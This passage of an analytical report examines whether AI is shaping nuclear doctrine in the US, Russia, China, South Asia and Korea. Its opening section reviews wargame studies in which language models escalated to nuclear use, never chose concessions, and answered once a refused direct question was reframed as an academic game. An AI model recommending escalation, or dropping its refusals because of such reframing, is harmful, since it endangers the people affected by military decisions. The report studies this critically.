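GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another, though he concedes that the deadline games also had different scenarios. Wording can matter as much as a deadline. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine models tested took part when the same decision was presented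 as a move in an academic game. A military planner's request would probably look more like the game than the direct question.

In an earlier experiment, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues simulated eight nations controlled by language models (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated at times, often unpredictably, and tended to start arms races, but they used nuclear weapons only rarely, much less often than the models in Payne's games. Those games began in a nuclear crisis and rewarded escalation, so the difference does not show that newer models are more warlike.

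In Payne's scoring, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths carried no direct penalty. In one scenario, the prompt said that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to pre-empt meant "certain destruction". Gemini chose all-out war in that scenario, which mostly shows that it accepted the prompt's premise. Vaddi similarly points out that when organisers of human wargames want to study how to restore peace after nuclear use, someone in the game has to use a nuclear weapon.

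The games are also weak evidence of what leaders would do, because the models played leaders rather than advising them, and no person could reject their choices. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models behaved more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. That comparison is more useful, but the experts were not facing a real crisis either. Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He expected newer models to soon replace the ones he tested, which had happened by December 2026.

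The experiments are better evidence about AI advice. If a staff officer defined success as territory held by Friday, an AI could recommend nuclear use when it would not have done so under a different definition. It might also leave out ways to end the crisis. The models in Payne's study could make eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but never chose one, even when losing.

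### Why change may stay slow

Nuclear forces take a long time to replace. McGuire described submarine procurement as making decisions for 30 to 50 years ahead, so a government that loses confidence in its submarines today will still depend on them for decades.

Military caution slows adoption too. Horowitz notes that the difficulty of testing AI thoroughly enough for critical systems has been a major obstacle in the American military. AI Frontiers adds that nuclear forces have less use for AI than conventional forces, which must repeatedly find moving targets, attack them and check the results. Nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance, though mobile missile launchers are an exception that is important for a disarming strike.

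Political leaders are also unlikely to let a computer make a decision as important as whether to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that this is true of elected leaders, who trust their own judgement and fear a public outcry, and even more so of autocrats. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a launch. The United States and China have both said that humans should control nuclear use.

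That reluctance may not last once a nuclear war has begun. Ford sees some logic in letting AI attack the enemy's remaining nuclear forces without human approval in an all-out war. McGuire insists that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects leaders to delegate many later decisions, perhaps to AI. If leaders delegated those decisions after a limited strike, they would give up control when they needed it to keep the war limited.

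For now, the Pentagon has other priorities for AI, as Scharre and Depp found in June 2026.

Doctrine can change quickly even when procurement is slow. In mid-2021 McGuire suggested that the United States declare it would not use AI to make nuclear launch decisions, and he recalls that defence officials found the idea strange. The following year, the government promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop". That change was towards caution, but a president could order greater reliance on launch on warning just as quickly, because the sensors and missiles already exist.

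The Pentagon's priorities are also only partly reassuring. Armed forces are adopting AI fastest in conventional war, where Ford thinks it could create greater nuclear risks than it would inside nuclear command. A government that sees a rival's AI find and destroy command posts within hours may rewrite its nuclear orders even if neither side has put any AI into its nuclear forces.

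## Doctrine in the United States, Russia and China

The United States warned in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on its nuclear command, and Russia issued a similar warning in 2020. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it has built hundreds of missile silos and much of the equipment it would need to launch from them quickly. Fear that weapons and command systems would not survive an attack explains much of this. AI explains far less, partly because most of these changes came before AI models could break into defended networks.

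For AI to count as a cause of a change in doctrine, officials should have mentioned it, or the change should at least be hard to explain by older worries such as missile defence, accurate conventional missiles and a rival's growing arsenal. Neither test is conclusive, because guidance on using nuclear weapons is secret and governments rarely publish all their reasons.

### The 2018 American warning

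In February 2018 the first Trump administration published a Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy. It repeated that the United States would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", and added that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, and their warning systems. An enemy that blinded warning satellites during a conventional war, or shut down a command centre with malware, would therefore risk a nuclear reply even if it killed nobody.

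The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review warned that the ageing US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system faced new threats in space and cyberspace, and that rivals might use nuclear weapons on a small scale. Few published doctrines connect command vulnerability and nuclear use so directly. But the review did not list AI among the threats to NC3, and at the time no AI model could carry out a long intrusion by itself.

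The same review called for more low-yield weapons, for a different reason. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* quotes the administration's argument that such weapons would deter regional aggression by showing adversaries that they could gain nothing from limited nuclear escalation. The Navy then put a low-yield warhead, the W76-2, on some of its submarine missiles. This was a change towards limited options, but its stated aim was to deter a rival's small nuclear strike and had little to do with protecting American command.

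The Biden administration dropped the explicit reference to attacks on command systems from its own 2022 review, but still allowed for nuclear use after some non-nuclear attacks. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, notes that both reviews allowed for using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances.

The 2018 wording now seems to be back in force. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told the Senate in March 2026 that the 2018 review was sufficient and that he had no plans for a new one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August he again praised the review's work on declaratory policy and said there was nothing to improve in its language on extreme circumstances (Department of War, *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, 2026).

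AI could make this old warning more dangerous even if its wording stays the same. In 2018 only a few states could hope to break into an American warning or command network. If cheap models let more states and criminal groups break into the contractors and commercial satellites that support those networks, more incidents will resemble the attack the United States has warned about. Officials would have to work out who was responsible and whether the intruder was spying or preparing a strike. The warning does not oblige a president to respond with nuclear weapons, so the president could wait for an answer.

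### The strategy drafted under Colby

Before he took office, Colby argued that American nuclear forces were designed too much for one devastating blow. The Pentagon began a review of its nuclear employment guidance instead of a new posture review. Colby did not intend to make the result public. In the transcript, he defends this secrecy as a return to the practice of the Cold War, when the government kept NSC 68, a founding strategy paper, secret until the 1970s.

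On 5 August 2026, Gordon Lubold and Dan De Luce of NBC News reported the outline of a classified strategy that emphasises shorter-range tactical weapons in a regional war with China or Russia. They cited five people familiar with the plans, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/6/26* (2026) excerpts their account. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, though some are as destructive as strategic ones. Colby and Admiral Correll, the head of STRATCOM, discussed the review publicly in Omaha, also on 5 August.

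The draft also reportedly puts less weight on damage limitation, which requires forces that can destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are fired. Colby addressed this indirectly when, as Liang quotes him, he said he wanted a plan that did not depend on blowing up the world or on believing that the United States could "take them out" and solve the problem. He also said that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other, which comes close to accepting that each is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Washington has traditionally refused Chinese requests to acknowledge this mutual vulnerability.

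Colby's main argument is about credibility. He doubts that rivals believe the United States would launch long-range missiles at their nuclear forces over a regional dispute, and he expects that a president offered only that option would probably refuse it. He wants options proportionate to "non-existential" American interests. Schlesinger made much the same case in 1974, and Colby credited him in Omaha.

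American officials also point to their rivals' weapons. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) describes their fear that Russia or China could use a small nuclear weapon and leave the president to choose between doing nothing and replying with overwhelming force. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called theatre nuclear forces, which are built for a regional war, the most destabilising nuclear weapons.

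The number of targets is another reason to question damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 1,800 promptly deliverable warheads. Aiming two at each of the roughly 320 silos in China's new missile fields would use about 640, more than a third of the total, even if many of the silos were empty. The rest would have to cover China's mobile missiles and submarines and the whole Russian arsenal.

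Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the main question is whether the United States will try to keep its damage-limiting capabilities ahead of both Russia and China at once, especially by the mid-2030s. He thinks the preference for regional weapons suggests it will not, at least in the short term, but he does not expect it to give up those capabilities against either country.

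The Pentagon is reportedly giving disarming strikes less emphasis just as AI is advancing quickly, which is hard to square with Pimpale's theory that a lead in AI could make such a strike tempting. Its officials may doubt that AI will find enough of the missiles, or may not want to plan around a capability that nobody has demonstrated. They could also be pursuing that capability in secret programmes outside the review.

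### Arguments over the new strategy

Supporters say that a greater number of limited options would prevent nuclear use. Correll calls his aim "escalation maneuver", a range of responses from cyber and other non-kinetic tools through conventional weapons to a limited nuclear exchange and beyond. He thinks a greater variety of launchers would also leave an enemy unsure what was in the region, and so more reluctant to use nuclear weapons there. Amato (2026), in *Not Imaginary*, also defends low-yield weapons as the answer to a real gap in deterrence.

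Colby stresses that the plan adds options without removing any. Kommersant's *Тактика вместо стратегии* (2026) suggests that the plan is also meant to reassure allies that Washington would defend them. The Russian newspaper compares the approach to "escalate to de-escalate", the label Western analysts have long applied to Russia.

Some critics want to keep the emphasis on strategic superiority. They argue that a threat to use a tactical weapon is believable only if the United States would have the advantage in a larger nuclear war, because an enemy that expected to do well in that war could escalate. A senior congressional aide told NBC that the study was badly out of line with President Trump's stated aims. Some members of Congress fear that the armed forces would become less ready to use strategic weapons, according to The Insider's *NBC*.

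The Arms Control Association says damage limitation encourages Russia and China to build more weapons and to launch them sooner in a crisis, and it would welcome an end to the policy. But it strongly opposes the other half of the plan, which is to add more tactical weapons. Its director, Daryl Kimball, told NBC that nobody can guarantee even the most limited nuclear use against another nuclear state would stay limited. Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame in which a limited exchange ended in catastrophe. One wargame is weak evidence about a real war, but the plan's supporters have no better evidence that escalation would stop.

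Maxim Starchak, a researcher at Queen's University in Canada, told The Insider that Moscow and Beijing still believe that using a nuclear weapon of any size risks global nuclear war. He concludes that the new options would strengthen deterrence more than the ability to fight a war. But if he is right about their view, a president who used one of these weapons hoping to keep a war small would be taking a much bigger risk than Colby's argument allows.

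Correll's argument also conflicts with one Colby made in Omaha. Colby said leaders in a regional nuclear crisis might have very little time to decide, and that one side could misread a military move as preparation for a total attack, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). Keeping an enemy unsure which launchers carry nuclear weapons might make it more cautious before a war, but would make such a misreading more likely once fighting had started.

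Rivals will also see the plan's alarming new missiles in budgets, tests and satellite images, but not its reassuring change to secret targeting guidance. Meanwhile, Congress has paid to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on its land-based missiles. Russian or Chinese planners who looked only at the hardware could conclude that the United States wanted both more tactical weapons and a better disarming strike.

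Reactions in Chinese and Russian media are hostile, though the critics quoted here do not speak for their governments. In Global Times' *Pentagon mulls new nuclear strategy targeting China, Russia* (2026), the Chinese military expert Zhang Junshe accuses Washington of deliberately lowering the nuclear threshold. The article also cites the Russian analyst Dmitry Trenin, who expects that deploying more American tactical weapons in Europe and Asia would turn regional conflicts into global ones and put the United States in more danger.

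### AI's part in the American review

The published accounts of the review do not give AI as a reason for it. Colby and Correll justified the new options by citing credibility, the limited stakes of regional wars, and Russian and Chinese weapons. Colby's remark about short decision times comes closest to the argument about threats to command systems, but he was describing the pace of a crisis and did not say that an enemy might disable American NC3.

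None of the accounts links Correll's August warning about AI-aided cyberattacks and targeting to the demand for tactical weapons, and Colby was already arguing for limited options by 2014. AI may matter more in carrying out the strategy, since software that drafts and compares strike plans would help planners produce the range of options Colby wants.

It is also unclear whether the United States would use these options first. Colby and Correll said that declaratory policy, which permits first use, would stay the same. Correll says the purpose is deterrence. But Liang points to a 2022 report in which Colby and a co-author, as part of a debate about how to stop an invasion of Taiwan, recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry. A state that prepares to fire first because it may lose a conventional war has a motive for limited nuclear use even if it does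 not fear for its command systems.

### The strategy's status in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no public evidence showed that the administration had adopted the strategy. The Insider reported in August that there had been no formal decisions. On 24 November two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a classified briefing on the review, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*. They described the strategy as still in development and urged him to abandon it.

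The senators also asked about the Rapid Capabilities Program, which aims to cut the time needed to field a new nuclear weapon from ten years to between three and five. Kommersant's *Мал да опасен* reports that the Pentagon had refused the Senate a briefing on the programme. The senators sent Hegseth 20 questions and set a deadline of 15 December.

American law requires the executive branch to give Congress a summary of changes to nuclear employment guidance 60 days before they take effect. If the Pentagon sent the summary on 5 December 2026, it could not lawfully apply the new guidance until 3 February 2027. It would already have some suitable weapons, including the W76-2 warhead and the B61-12 bomb, but others would take longer. The Navy plans to field a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile by 2032. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee backed two more theatre weapons (Liang, *U.S.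 Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, 2026).

### Russia's principles of 2020 and 2024

President Vladimir Putin published Russia's principles of nuclear deterrence for the first time in June 2020. They set out four conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. Two were already in its public military doctrine: an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The third was reliable information that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies. The fourth was enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces.

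The fourth condition closely resembles the American warning of 2018. The Russian text uses *vozdeistvie*, a broad word for acting on something, so the condition could cover jamming or a cyberattack as well as bombs. It does not require the enemy to have used a nuclear weapon, so a Russian leader could invoke it to use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war if the command system began to fail.

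The condition may not have been new, since an earlier version of the principles, approved in 2010, was secret and could have contained it. Officials may have made the condition public to discourage NATO from attacking Russian radars or command posts in a conventional war. The published document also lists the military dangers that Russian deterrence is meant to counter, which include missile defence, precise conventional weapons, hypersonic missiles, strike drones and weapons in space, but not AI.

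Putin approved a new version of Russia's nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. It treats an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear power as a joint attack by both (Белкин, 2026, *Пентагон готовит новую ядерную стратегию против России и Китая*). It also lowers the threshold for a nuclear response to conventional aggression, from a threat to the state's existence to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It adds a second kind of warning, which is reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off and are crossing the Russian border. The new version keeps the condition about disrupting a nuclear response.

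The war in Ukraine is enough to explain these changes without AI. Putin outlined them in September 2024, while Ukraine was asking for permission to fire Western long-range missiles into Russia. He signed the final version two days after news broke that Washington had agreed. The new condition on air attack points towards faster retaliation, and AI can make large groups of drones more effective, but Russia had good reason to worry about drones and cruise missiles that used no AI.

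### How Russia has responded to attacks

Ukraine has since tested some of Russia's warnings. In May 2024, while the 2020 principles were in force, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia, part of the network that detects nuclear missiles. On 1 June 2025, after the revision, Ukrainian drones launched from trucks destroyed or damaged nuclear-capable bombers at several Russian air bases. Ukraine's security service said those drones combined AI with human control. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons.

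Neither attack came close to preventing Russian retaliation. One radar is a small part of a network that also includes satellites, and most of Russia's strategic warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The same damage during a war with the United States would look much more like the start of a disarming strike.

The 2025 attack is still useful evidence of how quickly doctrine changes. AI had helped a weaker opponent hit part of Russia's nuclear force, which is close to the kind of event that, in theory, should frighten a government into rewriting its doctrine. Yet Белкин, writing in August 2026, dates Russia's last revision to November 2024. Moscow may have changed its secret guidance, but it has not revised its public doctrine in response.

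Moscow has instead taken protective steps, such as changing Putin's security arrangements after the Iran war. Washington has taken protective steps too. Correll cited Ukraine's attack on the bombers as a warning that American forces were exposed. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that a Pentagon council endorsed his command's new requirements for countering the threat. In March 2026, unidentified drones had entered the airspace of Barksdale Air Force Base, home to three squadrons of B-52 bombers.

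### Small strikes or larger ones

Russian military writers have long discussed "dosed" strikes, which would do just enough damage to persuade an enemy to stop. Official documents are less specific. Russia's 2017 naval policy states that showing readiness to use non-strategic nuclear weapons can deter an enemy as a conflict escalates, but it does not commit Russia to using them.

Fear of American counterforce could lead Russian planners to prefer a larger first strike, because a dosed strike works only if enough weapons survive in reserve. Since this fear depends on what Russia believes the United States can do, exaggerated claims about AI's ability to find mobile missiles could encourage plans for a larger strike even if the technology didn't work.

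If so, the American draft could push Russian plans both toward and away from a small strike. Less emphasis on damage limitation would make Russia's reserve safer, and a small strike therefore more useful. More American tactical weapons would give the United States a ready reply to such a strike. The published Russian principles give conditions for nuclear use but not the number of weapons, so outsiders cannot tell which way Russian planning has gone.

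### China's silos and its no-first-use promise

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in an arms control white paper in November 2025. Its nuclear posture, however, has changed substantially. In the summer of 2021, American researchers examining commercial satellite images found three missile fields under construction in the country's north and west, with room for about 320 silos. Before then, China had about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles and relied mainly on mobile launchers. The Pentagon estimated in its 2025 report on the Chinese military that more than 100 of the new silos held missiles.

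The Chinese government has never explained the silos in detail, saying only that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. The silos may be meant to absorb American warheads, since an attacker that cannot tell which are loaded has to hit all of them. They may also be meant to let China launch on warning, since a silo cannot move to avoid an attack but a solid-fuelled missile inside it can fire within minutes.

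China's interest in launch on warning predates the silos. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, describes launching after confirming that enemy nuclear missiles are on their way but before they land. In 2019 Putin said Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. The Pentagon calls the emerging Chinese posture "early warning counterstrike" and reports that China has satellites that can detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds. It also reports that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession during an exercise in December 2024.

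Taken together, this is good evidence that China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but weaker evidence that Chinese leaders have decided to rely on it. In the United States, too, the ability to launch quickly does not commit a president to using it. The Pentagon also has an interest in describing Chinese forces as threatening, although anyone with satellite images can check the silos.

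If China launched on a false alarm, it would break its no-first-use promise by mistake. This used to be unlikely because China kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. Loaded silos ready for rapid launch would remove some of that protection.

The Arms Control Association reports that China test-fired a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific in July 2026. A more dependable submarine force would give China less reason to launch quickly, because it could wait out an attack and still retaliate. Chinese state television has also shown an H-6N bomber carrying a nuclear-capable missile during an anti-ship exercise, according to a South China Morning Post report excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment. China could use such a missile for a limited nuclear strike at sea, but it could also use it to retaliate in kind for an American tactical strike, so the missile does not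 show that China's no-first-use promise has changed.

### Chinese fears of AI-aided tracking

Chinese specialists worry that the United States could combine satellites, drones and AI to track the mobile launchers on which China's retaliation has long depended. This worry is the most plausible way for AI to have influenced any of the three countries' postures. If mobile launchers become easier to find, silos are at less of a disadvantage, and launching before the enemy's missiles arrive becomes a more attractive way to avoid losing the weapons. Su and colleagues predict that kind of response from a state that thinks it is falling behind in technology.

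Lora Saalman described a related fear in *Fear of False Negatives* (2018). Western writers on AI and early warning tend to worry about false alarms, but she found Chinese experts more concerned about missing a real attack, particularly one by stealthy or very fast American weapons. A government with that fear might want AI in its warning system even if it produced a few more false alarms. Those extra false alarms would be dangerous in peacetime, as the earlier example of warning errors showed.

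These experts do not set policy, however, and the timing counts against AI as the cause of China's new posture. The textbook discussed launch on warning in 2013, and work on the silos was under way by 2021. Chinese officials and scholars had complained for years before that about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. Those threats are enough to explain why China wanted more missiles and faster warning. Concern about AI could have strengthened the case, and may matter more to keeping the new posture than it did to adopting it.

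Command vulnerability is not a strong explanation either, because launch on warning requires the command system to work at its fastest. A government that mainly feared losing its command system would have more reason to delegate launch authority or build extra communication links. There is no public sign that China has delegated that authority.

Colby's remark that neither country can dominate could ease Chinese fears of a disarming strike if leaders in Beijing believed it. But they have little reason to rely on a conference comment when American guidance is secret and a later president could reverse it. The silos and satellites will also last much longer than any one administration.

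### How strongly AI explains each change

The ratings in the last column depend on whether officials cited AI and whether older causes already explain the change. "Partly pre-emption" means a state might use nuclear weapons first, in response to a non-nuclear attack on its forces or command.

| State | Change | Direction | Strength of the AI link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 2018 review names attacks on nuclear command as possible grounds for nuclear use | Partly pre-emption | None stated; fear for command is explicit |
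| **United States** | 2018 review calls for more low-yield weapons | Limited use | None stated; officials cited regional aggression |
| **United States** | 2026 draft stresses tactical weapons and reportedly plays down damage limitation; no sign of adoption by early December | Limited use, and away from disarming strikes | Weak; officials cited credibility and rivals' weapons |
| **Russia** | 2020 principles publish conditions covering missile warnings and attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response | Partly pre-emption; faster retaliation | None stated; fear for command is explicit |
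| **Russia** | 2024 principles lower the conventional threshold and add warning of a mass air attack | Limited use possible; faster retaliation | Weak; the war in Ukraine explains most of it |
| **China** | New silos and warning satellites, seen in its posture since about 2021 | Faster retaliation | Weak to moderate; experts fear AI-aided tracking, but the trend is older |
| **China** | No-first-use promise repeated in 2025 | None | None |

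## Doctrine in South Asia and on the Korean Peninsula

A 2022 North Korean law provides for an immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The warnings about such attacks that the United States issued in 2018 and Russia issued in 2020 leave the response to the president. Pakistan has published no rule like North Korea's, although an Indian missile hit an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear headquarters in May 2025. North Korea and Pakistan each face a neighbour with stronger conventional forces and missiles that can reach them within minutes.

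### The strike on Nur Khan

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and began air and missile strikes on 7 May. On 10 May it fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi. The Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, has its headquarters near the base. The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) counts Nur Khan among 11 military installations India targeted in the operation. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, later acknowledged that India had hit Rawalpindi.

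Pakistan's military said the same day that Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. The defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. A ceasefire followed within hours.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Sharif, made the best-known claim about the strike in July. According to NDTV's *Had 30-45 seconds to react*, he told a Pakistani news channel that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile might carry a nuclear warhead. A BrahMos flies a little under a kilometre a second, so it would cover about 30 to 40 kilometres in that time, and Nur Khan is farther than that from Indian-held territory. If Sanaullah's figure is right, the 30 to 45 seconds probably began when Pakistani radar picked up the missile or officers recognised its target.

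Sanaullah is a politician and former interior minister, and Pakistan benefits if other countries believe that Indian strikes could start a nuclear war. More time might not have helped much, because radar cannot show what is inside a warhead, and officers would have had to judge from the circumstances. India had been using conventional weapons for days and promises not to use nuclear weapons first. A few missiles aimed at air bases also do not look much like a nuclear first strike.

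Pakistan had faced a similar problem in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a conventional BrahMos missile into Pakistani territory during maintenance. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* reports that India apparently gave no warning and waited two days to comment publicly. Pakistan may not have tracked the missile correctly, and its air force reportedly halted all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours.

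Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons in either case. The 2022 accident happened in peacetime, though, and in 2025 India hit an air base near the command centres rather than the centres themselves. Neither case shows what Pakistan would do if its leaders began to lose contact with their nuclear forces.

### AI in the May 2025 fighting

Su and colleagues write that the BrahMos missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. Their only source is a blog post from a Pakistani think tank, which is weak evidence for a claim about an Indian weapon. A missile also doesn't need AI to hit a large, fixed target like an air base. Even if the claim is true, the missile's speed and Pakistan's radar coverage would explain the short warning.

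AI may have played a larger part in choosing targets. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) report that an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94 per cent. They infer that about one strike in seventeen could be wrong. That goes too far, because the figure might describe how often the software identified an object correctly, before anyone checked its answer or decided to fire. They also have the officer's account second-hand, and it does not show that the system chose Nur Khan as a target.

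Nazir and Imtiaz also describe AI-generated audio that spread on social media in the hours after the 10 May strikes. In it, a senior Pakistani commander appeared to declare a nuclear alert. Faked satellite images of destroyed airfields circulated at the same time. There is no sign that either government acted on the recording, but it could have frightened Indian officials without anyone breaking into a Pakistani network.

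### Pakistan's short-range weapons

*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen and Korda, 2025) estimates that Pakistan has about 170 nuclear warheads and could have around 200 by the late 2020s. Pakistan has never promised not to use them first. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran the Strategic Plans Division, told Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered much of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised the country internally. He did not list an attack on nuclear command.

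Pakistan calls its current policy "full spectrum deterrence", a phrase from the government's 2022 security policy quoted in Chawla's *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture, Capability and Quest for Full-Spectrum Deterrence* (2022). It means having nuclear weapons for every level of war, from battlefield use to strikes on enemy cities. The short-range weapons are a response to "Cold Start", an Indian plan to invade quickly and seize a limited area before Pakistan could mobilise. An earlier edition of SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* quotes a retired member of the National Command Authority, who said in 2015 that such weapons had "blocked the avenues for serious military operations by the other side".

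Pakistan's doctrine of early, limited nuclear use grew out of fear of Indian tanks. Its Nasr missile has a range of only 60 to 70 kilometres, so the launchers must be near the front, where Indian troops could overrun them or jam their communications. To keep the option of using these weapons, Pakistani leaders might have to give field commanders more authority early in a war. Indian software that located launchers faster would give Pakistani leaders less time to decide.

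In May 2025 India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan but sent no army across the border, avoiding the situation the short-range weapons were meant for. Pakistan's most visible response was also conventional. In August 2025 Sharif announced a new army command for conventional rockets and missiles. That November a constitutional amendment created a commander of strategic forces, whom the prime minister must choose from the army. Neither change publicly lowered the threshold for nuclear use.

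Su and colleagues think Sanaullah's 30 to 45 seconds gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its nuclear response with AI. Officially, Pakistan argues for restraint. It has warned the UN General Assembly that AI in nuclear weapon systems could lead to miscalculation, and in 2024 it endorsed an international text on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. Neither that text nor China's 2024 agreement with the United States rules out AI in warning systems.

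### India's no-first-use promise

Under its 2003 doctrine, India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a biological or chemical attack. It also promises massive retaliation for a nuclear attack, even one on Indian troops abroad. Only a political council led by the prime minister can authorise a launch, and a separate executive council advises it.

India's promise of massive retaliation has the weakness that James Schlesinger saw in American policy in 1974. If Pakistan fired one small nuclear weapon at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, India would have to break that promise or destroy Pakistani cities and accept the loss of some of its own. A counterforce strike might seem to avoid this choice. In 2019 the political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued that India was developing options to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, possibly before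 Pakistan could fire them. They cited remarks by senior officials, as well as accurate missiles, surveillance and missile defences that India would not need just to hit cities.

Other explanations fit the same evidence. India also has to deter China, which is farther away and has a larger arsenal. Retired officials do not set policy, and although the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in August 2019 that the future of India's no-first-use pledge would depend on circumstances, the government has not withdrawn it. A disarming strike would also be very risky, because destroying 90 per cent of Pakistan's 170 warheads would leave 17.

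The debate over launch readiness concerns India's Agni missiles, some of which now come in sealed canisters. Crews can keep a warhead attached to a canistered missile on its mobile launcher, which saves time but removes the safeguard of storing the two apart. Su and colleagues cite the argument that India is developing the ability to launch on warning. They add that India has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range warning radars.

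Canisters also protect missiles from the weather and help crews retaliate after an attack, so they are weak evidence of a launch-on-warning policy. The radar under discussion would reportedly have a range of 6,000 kilometres, which suggests that India wants it to detect launches from China. It would do little against a Pakistani missile that arrives within minutes. If India did adopt launch on warning, a false alarm could lead it, like China, to break its no-first-use promise by mistake.

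### South Korea's plans to strike first

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but the United States has promised to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Nam's *Can South Korea's missile command deter a nuclear North?* describes South Korea's own defence plan, which relies on conventional missiles. A plan called Kill Chain provides for striking first if South Korea detects signs of an impending North Korean missile attack. Missile defences would try to intercept any missiles North Korea still launched. If a nuclear weapon hit the South, the Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation plan would target North Korea's nuclear command.

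Nam, a former head of South Korea's defence research agency, says this framework has stayed the same since the government announced it a decade ago. In his account, South Korea would strike the North's command system only after a nuclear attack. *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, includes the command system among Kill Chain's pre-emptive targets. North Korean leaders could hardly rely on Nam's more limited version, because the missiles meant for retaliation could also be used to strike first.

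Finding the targets would be difficult. Nam writes that North Korea recently deployed 250 launchers, each with four tubes, for short-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. Han (2026) estimates in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* that the country has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons, so at least 900 of the 1,000 tubes must be empty or hold conventional missiles. South Korea would have to find out which launchers carried nuclear warheads or attack them all. If it attacked all 250 and each attack had a 95 per cent chance of success, about a dozen launchers with 50 tubes would survive.

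South Korea's own missiles may add to the pressure to fire early. Eveleth (2026), in *KTSSMing Them Softly*, reports that in 2024 South Korea deployed more than 300 short-range missiles in fixed concrete bunkers, clustered at three sites near the border. A few North Korean nuclear weapons might destroy many of them, so in a crisis South Korean commanders would have a reason to use the missiles before losing them. Daniel Ellsberg saw the same problem in exposed American missiles in Europe.

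### North Korea's 2022 law

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament replaced a 2013 law on nuclear weapons with a more detailed one. The new law keeps all decisions on nuclear use with Kim Jong Un. But if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, according to the translation in 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022).

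A separate part of the law lists five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons. One is an attack, even a conventional one, on its leaders or nuclear command. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, notes that North Korea, unlike Russia, claims the right to act when such an attack is only imminent. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* describes other conditions broad enough to include ending a long conventional war and surviving a domestic crisis.

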